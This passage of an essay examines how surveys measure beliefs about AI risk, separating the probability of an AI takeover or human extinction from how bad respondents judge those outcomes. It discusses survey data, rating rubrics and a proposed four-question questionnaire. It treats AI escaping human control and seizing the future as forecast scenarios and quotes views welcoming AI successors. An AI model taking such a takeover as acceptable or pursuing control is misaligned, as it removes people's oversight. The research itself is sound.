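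A wording experiment could do better, without requiring anyone to admit to an unpopular view. The organisers would randomly ask half the sample how likely AI is to cause human extinction, and the other half how likely it is to cause "an extremely bad outcome", with no example in brackets. Anyone who thinks extinction is extremely bad should rate an extremely bad outcome at least as likely as extinction. People who think AI poses no such risk would answer zero to either question. If a larger share answered zero about an extremely bad outcome than about extinction, the difference would be a minimum estimate of the share who expect some chance of extinction and don't think it extremely bad. Carla, for example, would answer 5% if asked about extinction and 0% if asked about an extremely bad outcome.

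A survey the size of AI Impacts' could detect this if indifferent respondents were fairly common. Suppose 20% of people answer zero to the extinction question and 25% answer zero to the other. The organisers would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, and 2,778 researchers took part in 2023. If the figures were 24% and 25%, they would need about 29,000 in each group, which is more than AI Impacts contacted in total that year.

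## Asking separately about probability, badness and acceptable risk

A wording experiment could estimate how many respondents wouldn't mind extinction, but it couldn't show what any one of them expects or values. To learn that, researchers have to ask each respondent both how likely an outcome is and how bad it would be. No large survey appears to have done this for AI takeover, but several surveys and experiments have done parts of it.

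### What counts as doom

One set of short polls, written for effective altruists, began by asking what people meant by "doom". Respondents saw eleven futures in rough order of badness and picked the mildest one they would still call doom. The worst was a catastrophe of suffering, and in the mildest everyone's welfare rose dramatically but inequality grew. The others included futures in which AI kept about a thousand people alive in a space station, killed a tenth of humanity while taking control, or took control without bloodshed and made people much better off but stopped them from settling space.

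About 80% of the 21 respondents didn't count disempowerment as doom. In later polls, the median respondent gave a 15% chance that human-level AI would cause mass deaths, and a 15% chance that it would disempower humanity without causing mass deaths. One person gave 15% and 60%, and counted even a gentle takeover as doom because it would forfeit most of what humanity could achieve in space. That implies a P(doom) of 75%, compared with 15% under the majority's definition.

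The sample was tiny and self-selected, and some of the later polls had only five to seven answers, so the results are weak evidence of what anyone else thinks. A single ordered list also works only if people agree about which futures are worse. Someone who considers permanent surveillance worse than human extinction has no good way to answer.

Another participant objected to the futures in the middle of the list, arguing that powerless people would soon end up dead. This is a forecast, but the poll had asked only which futures would count as doom. People can answer with a forecast even when a question is written to separate how bad an outcome is from how likely it is.

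### Severity by rubric

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked a much larger group about likelihood and severity together. They surveyed 272 AI risk specialists from 37 countries in three rounds in late 2025, showing them each other's answers and reasons between rounds. For each of 24 risks, such as misinformation or AI pursuing its own goals, specialists who knew the subject spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. The forecasts covered five years.

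The researchers did not leave "catastrophic" to the respondents' judgment. They gave them a rubric covering ten kinds of harm, with a threshold for each level. These are some of the thresholds for the top level:

| Kind of harm | Catastrophic |
|---|---|
| Physical | More than 1 million deaths, or an existential threat to humanity |
| Financial | Losses of $100 billion or more |
| Human rights | Complete abolition of rights, or a global catastrophe for them |
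| Democracy | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |
| Privacy | A total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

Carla, the indifferent respondent, would have to count a bloodless takeover that abolished everyone's rights as catastrophic, whether or not she minded it, so her answer could be used as a forecast. But the researchers still made a value judgment when they put $100 billion, a million deaths and permanent tyranny at the same level. Saeri and colleagues concede that these thresholds may not be equivalent, and that permanent tyranny might belong closer to 100 million deaths.

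The top level of harm, "catastrophic", is also too broad to show how likely a takeover is. The specialists estimated that, without further precautions, AI that conflicts with human goals has about a 17% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, which could mean extinction or a very expensive accident. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing harm at this level. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against adding these figures together because the categories overlap.

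The study also combines likelihood and severity into an average score from 1 to 5, which hides much of the detail in the specialists' answers. AI with dangerous capabilities and competition between developers both scored 3.49, although the specialists put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% for the first and 16.6% for the second. The average also treats the five levels as equally spaced, but level three covers up to 99 deaths and level four up to a million, so moving from level three to level four can mean a few more deaths or hundreds of thousands more.

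The ten kinds of harm did not include harm to AI systems. The researchers told respondents to adapt the human rights column for the AI welfare risk, but many found this difficult, and the main charts omit the results. A respondent who values AI successors would have a similar problem, because the rubric covers what humans would lose in a takeover but not anything the AIs might gain.

### A limit on acceptable risk

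Some surveys ask how much risk would be acceptable instead of how bad an outcome would be. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, report a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Between April and July 2026, 111 national security practitioners took part, 87% of whom had worked for the US government or still did. They answered three questions about events and one about values:

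| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; middle half from 15% to 75% |
| Chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 | 26% of respondents said at least 10% |
| Chance that AI causes extinction within 50 years | Most said below 1% |
| Chance of catastrophe that society should accept for the benefits of AI leadership | 35% said below 1%, 26% said 5% or more, 24% were too uncertain |

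Asking about loss of control and extinction separately was worthwhile because many respondents evidently thought AI could well escape human control but was very unlikely to kill everyone. A single question about catastrophe would have hidden this. The question about loss of control is still vague, since it could cover both a takeover and a much smaller event, such as one program escaping onto the internet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the survey, describes the scenario as one with no way to regain control. The release also says that 33% of respondents expected it to happen, but 33% was the median probability respondents gave.

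The survey's best-known result is that 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above their own limit. That is 34 of the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions, or 31% of everyone who took part. Of the 56, 45% chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit, 16% chose the same range for both and 39% chose a lower one. Those who chose the same range aren't necessarily at their limit, since someone who thought the risk was 1.5% and would accept 4% could have ticked "1% to under 5%" twice. According to an appendix heading in the report, most experts place the risk above their threshold, but only 45% chose a higher range for the risk.

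A limit reflects several judgments at once. Suppose B is how much better the world would be if society pursued AI and it went well, compared with not pursuing it, and D is how much worse it would be after a catastrophe. Someone who weighs the two by their probabilities would accept a risk p as long as (1 − p)B is greater than pD, so her limit is

p* = B / (B + D)

A respondent who would accept at most a 1% risk of catastrophe thinks the catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as the benefits would be good, while a limit of 20% implies four times as bad. A high limit can therefore come from thinking the catastrophe would be mild or the benefits enormous. In the polls on doom, the median respondent would not accept a P(doom) of 1%. One person who expected a gentle takeover set the limit at 80%, partly because they thought AI would help to end poverty and ageing even if it were in charge.

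Some people reject this kind of weighing. The participant who objected to the middle of the list also thought that naming any substantial limit was like saying how many people you were willing to kill. The organiser replied that if doom means extinction, even a 0.01% chance amounts to roughly a million expected deaths, and asked whether the lives AI might save should count too. They disagreed about whether anyone may gamble with other people's lives, which the formula can't settle.

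The limits people state are also weak evidence of a settled view, because one earlier question can halve them. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked members of the public how likely extinction from any cause was this century, and how likely it would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answers were 5% and 30% in the United States, and 15% and 40% in China. In a separate experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first answered the second question about the death of everyone in a city of a million people. Their median threshold for human extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% in the other half. But when they compared preventing extinction with other goals, such as better healthcare, they gave it no higher priority than the other half did.

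### How bad extinction would be

Coleman and colleagues also asked whether human extinction within the next 100 years would be good, bad or neither. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66% to 70% said it would be bad, 7% to 9% said good, and 21% to 27% said neither.

This share is much larger than the 1% to 10% of AI developers who Critch guessed would accept human extinction, but the question didn't mention AI. Some respondents may have been thinking of the benefits to other species, or that nobody would be left to mind. Still, the result suggests that survey organisers shouldn't assume everyone would count extinction as "extremely bad".

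People who agree that extinction would be bad can disagree about why. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. A large majority ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked only those people whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying.

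If extinction is bad mainly because people die, the first difference is greater, because it involves four times as many deaths. The second is greater if the main loss is the future, since survivors could rebuild. In samples of 1,251 British and 855 American adults, the researchers randomly varied the description. The table gives the share who thought the second difference was greater:

| Version | Britain | United States |
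|---|---|---|
| Basic description | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants go on to live in a utopia | 77% | 67% |

A few sentences about the future changed many people's answers. Part of the reminder's effect may come from people giving the answer they thought was expected, but the utopia version, which added information about how good the future would be, had a much larger effect. In a separate study, people who considered reducing existential risk their most important cause answered the question. Of those who saw the basic description, 86% thought the second difference was greater, presumably because they already had the future in mind.

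A survey question about badness needs to specify what respondents should compare an outcome with and whose interests they should consider. If respondents are asked only "How bad would extinction be?", they have to imagine the alternative themselves, and two people with the same values can give different ratings because they imagine different alternatives.

The results also can't show how people would judge replacement by AI. In the utopia version, extinction meant the loss of "all of human knowledge and culture", but people who welcome AI successors, such as Richard Sutton, expect machines to preserve what they value most.

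### Grading whole futures

In 2022, Nate Soares of MIRI set out a more detailed way of separating events from value. He used several scenarios for who or what ends up shaping the future, including humans aided by superintelligent AI that does what they would ideally want, AI that isn't aligned with this, and aliens. For each one, he considered how likely the future was to fall into each of seven grades:

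- Strong utopia, with at least 95% of the future's potential value realised.
- Weak utopia, with more value lost, but the equivalent of a universe full of lives over 100 times as good as human lives today.
- Pretty good, with lives between one and 100 times as good as today's.
- Conscious "meh", with lives worse than the average human life in 2022 but better than hell.
- Unconscious "meh".
- Weak dystopia.
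- Strong dystopia.

Soares used this format to set out his own views, but it would also suit a survey. Someone who expects AI to take over and create billions of happy conscious machines could give the takeover a high probability and, separately, a high grade. People who are unsure how good AI rule would be could also show this by spreading probability across the grades, whereas a single rating would hide their uncertainty.

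A survey should describe the takeover in neutral terms, such as "without humans having agreed to it", because "misaligned" more strongly suggests a bad result. One reader, for example, objected that grading misaligned AI was pointless because it was bad by definition. This isn't quite right, because AI that doesn't do what humans would ideally want could still create something worthwhile by accident.

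Other readers asked whose values they should use, or said that no one could reason about such probabilities. For example, Soares gave about a 90% chance that fewer than 1% of randomly produced superintelligent systems would be conscious. One critic compared this to fan fiction, since nobody has observed a superintelligence or explained consciousness. That is a good reason to distrust precise answers, but anyone who says whether AI rule would be extremely bad is already relying on some view about what such AI would be like.

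The grades are also extremely impartial, giving no special weight to people alive today. A future in which AI killed everyone and filled the universe with blissful machines could still qualify as a weak utopia. A survey for governments would also have to ask what happens to people living now.

### A short questionnaire

A usable questionnaire could combine these ideas in four questions:

1. How likely is it that, by the end of 2050, AI systems will have gained control over the future without humans having agreed to it?
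2. Suppose this has happened. How likely is it that no humans will be alive 25 years later?
3. How good or bad would each of these outcomes be for people alive today: a takeover that humans survive, and a takeover followed by extinction?
4. How good or bad would each outcome be all things considered, including its effects on future people, animals and AI systems?

The ratings would run from −10 to +10. Zero would mean as good as a typical future in which humans stay in control, and −10 would mean as bad as everyone dying suddenly with nothing of value left. The deadline is 2050 because question 3 makes little sense if most people alive today would be dead before the takeover. Extinction should be rated close to −10 in question 3 whatever the respondent's moral views, so the question also checks whether respondents are reading carefully.

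Suppose Ella and Finn would both have answered 5% if asked how likely AI is to lead to an extremely bad outcome. These are their answers to the questionnaire, with the probabilities that follow from them:

| | Ella | Finn |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of takeover | 5% | 60% |
| Probability of extinction, given takeover | 40% | 25% |
| Takeover followed by extinction | 2% | 15% |
| Takeover that humans survive | 3% | 45% |
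| Survival under AI: people alive today | −6 | −1 |
| Survival under AI: all things considered | −8 | +2 |
| Extinction: people alive today | −10 | −10 |
| Extinction: all things considered | −10 | −1 |

Ella thinks AI will probably stay under control and that any takeover would be terrible, so her 5% is her probability of takeover. Finn thinks a takeover is 60% likely and extinction 15% likely, which is more than seven times Ella's estimate for extinction. He doesn't mind AI being in charge, and would be content for it to replace humanity if it were conscious. Only extinction caused by AI that isn't conscious seems extremely bad to him. He thinks there is a one in three chance that AI that wiped out humanity would not be conscious, so his answer is also 5%, a third of 15%.

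The two agree completely about what extinction would mean for people alive today. Their disagreement about values concerns everything else, and the third and fourth questions show this. A reader can also combine either person's forecast with whichever ratings seem right, by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its rating and adding the results:

| Ratings used | Ella's forecast | Finn's forecast |
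|---|---|---|
| The respondent's own, all things considered | −0.44 | +0.75 |
| The respondent's own, for people alive today | −0.38 | −1.95 |
| Ella's, all things considered | −0.44 | −5.1 |

Finn thinks the risk of takeover makes the future slightly better overall. But a government that exists to protect its current citizens should be more worried by his forecast than by Ella's, even if it uses his ratings. If it shares Ella's values, it should find his forecast more than ten times as alarming as hers. A reader who sees only that Finn and Ella both answered 5% can't tell any of this.

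Finn's rating of −1 for extinction shows that the questionnaire doesn't fully separate value judgments from predictions. He would rate extinction +4 if the AI were conscious and −10 if it weren't. He thinks consciousness is twice as likely as not, so the weighted average is about −0.7, which he rounds to −1. Organisers could ask about consciousness separately or have respondents spread probability over grades, as Soares did. Ratings will always depend on some predictions, but in this questionnaire those predictions don't affect the answers to the first two questions.

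The questionnaire also leaves out disasters that don't involve a takeover. Dev, who feared a permanent human dictatorship, would need another pair of questions about that.

### The costs of separation

This questionnaire requires six answers (two probabilities and four ratings) instead of the one required by a mixed question. Saeri and colleagues say they didn't divide their 24 risks further because the extra work would have been too much for respondents, and 21% of their specialists still didn't finish all three rounds. Six answers would add little to the national security survey, which took 30 to 50 minutes and paid $150, but they would take up a large part of a short survey. AI Impacts already gives many of its questions to random subsets of respondents, which would help here as long as the same people received all four questions.

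Uncertainty, as well as length, can lead people to leave questions unanswered. In the national security survey, 24% of those asked for an acceptable level of risk said they were too uncertain to name one. People who think hard about a value question may be the most reluctant to answer it with a number.

Conditional questions are also hard. Someone who thinks a takeover has a 0.1% chance has to imagine that it has happened and then predict what the AI would do. Some of the superforecasters who considered Carlsmith's last step seem to have reported their overall risk instead of the conditional probability. A mixed question has the same difficulty, because a careful respondent has to imagine the same takeover to decide whether it would be extremely bad. With separate answers, an organiser can at least spot some of the mistakes that a mixed question would hide.

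Rating scales cause a different problem, because one person's −6 may be another's −9. People can also seem to change their minds when the format changes. Coleman and colleagues found that 63% of one American sample agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. Another American sample, asked to rank eight issues, put it sixth on average, behind homelessness and law and order. Defining fixed points on the scale helps. Another option is to ask which of two differences is greater, as Schubert and colleagues did, which requires no scale. Such comparisons give less information, though, and can't be multiplied by a probability.

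People may also hide unpopular views. It is awkward to say that human extinction would be fine, particularly in an interview, which is how 16 of the national security practitioners answered. Finn doesn't have to reveal his opinion when he answers a mixed question, as he would if he rated badness directly. A direct rating could therefore undercount indifferent respondents, and the wording experiment described earlier would be a useful check for this.

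The most serious difficulty is how to combine the badness ratings. If two people disagree about the chance of a takeover, averaging their forecasts is reasonable, since both are estimating the same fact and their errors may partly cancel out. But Ella's −10 for extinction and Finn's −1 may not measure the same quantity, and philosophers disagree about whether they do. Their average of −5.5 describes a moral view that neither of them holds. Weighting everyone equally is a moral choice, and so is asking AI researchers, rather than the public, for the ratings.

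Averaging too early can also produce a misleading total. The mean of Ella's and Finn's probabilities for extinction is 8.5%, and multiplying this by their mean rating gives

8.5% × (−5.5) ≈ −0.47

Multiplying each person's probability by that person's own rating before averaging gives −0.20 and −0.15, with a mean of about −0.18. The first method makes extinction look more than twice as bad because it combines Finn's high probability with Ella's low rating. Survey organisers can avoid this by averaging only the forecasts and publishing the full range of ratings. This is less convenient for readers, who then have to choose their own values, but it shows them how much the ratings differ.

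### The case for one mixed question

A single question about "extremely bad" outcomes is short, and nearly everyone who is asked AI Impacts' five-category version answers it. That version is also the only question of its kind with comparable answers from AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and replacing it would end that series.

A question about badness can also cover disasters that nobody thought to list. A survey limited to takeover and extinction will miss Dev's dictatorship and any danger people first notice in 2028. Policymakers also tend to ask how likely AI is to go terribly wrong before asking about particular mechanisms, and a minister who has little time may prefer a single rough estimate to several precise ones.

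These are good reasons to keep the question, but it isn't enough on its own. Repeating a question gives comparable answers only if people keep understanding it the same way. Schubert and colleagues more than doubled the share of British respondents who found extinction uniquely bad by adding a short reminder about the long-term future, and AI researchers have heard much more about that subject since 2016. The mixed question also reflects how policymakers talk more closely than it reflects what they need to know. The director of MIT FutureTech told MIT Sloan that a 10% risk of catastrophe would be intolerable in nuclear power and aviation. A regulator applying such a standard to AI would have to define the catastrophe before setting a limit on its probability.

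An organiser can keep the old question, ask it first so that the new ones don't influence the answers, and then give the four-part questionnaire to a random half of the sample. If there is room for only one extra question, it should be about the probability of takeover. The answer wouldn't show whether Finn minded being replaced, but it would keep readers from mistaking his 5% for a prediction that humans would stay in charge.
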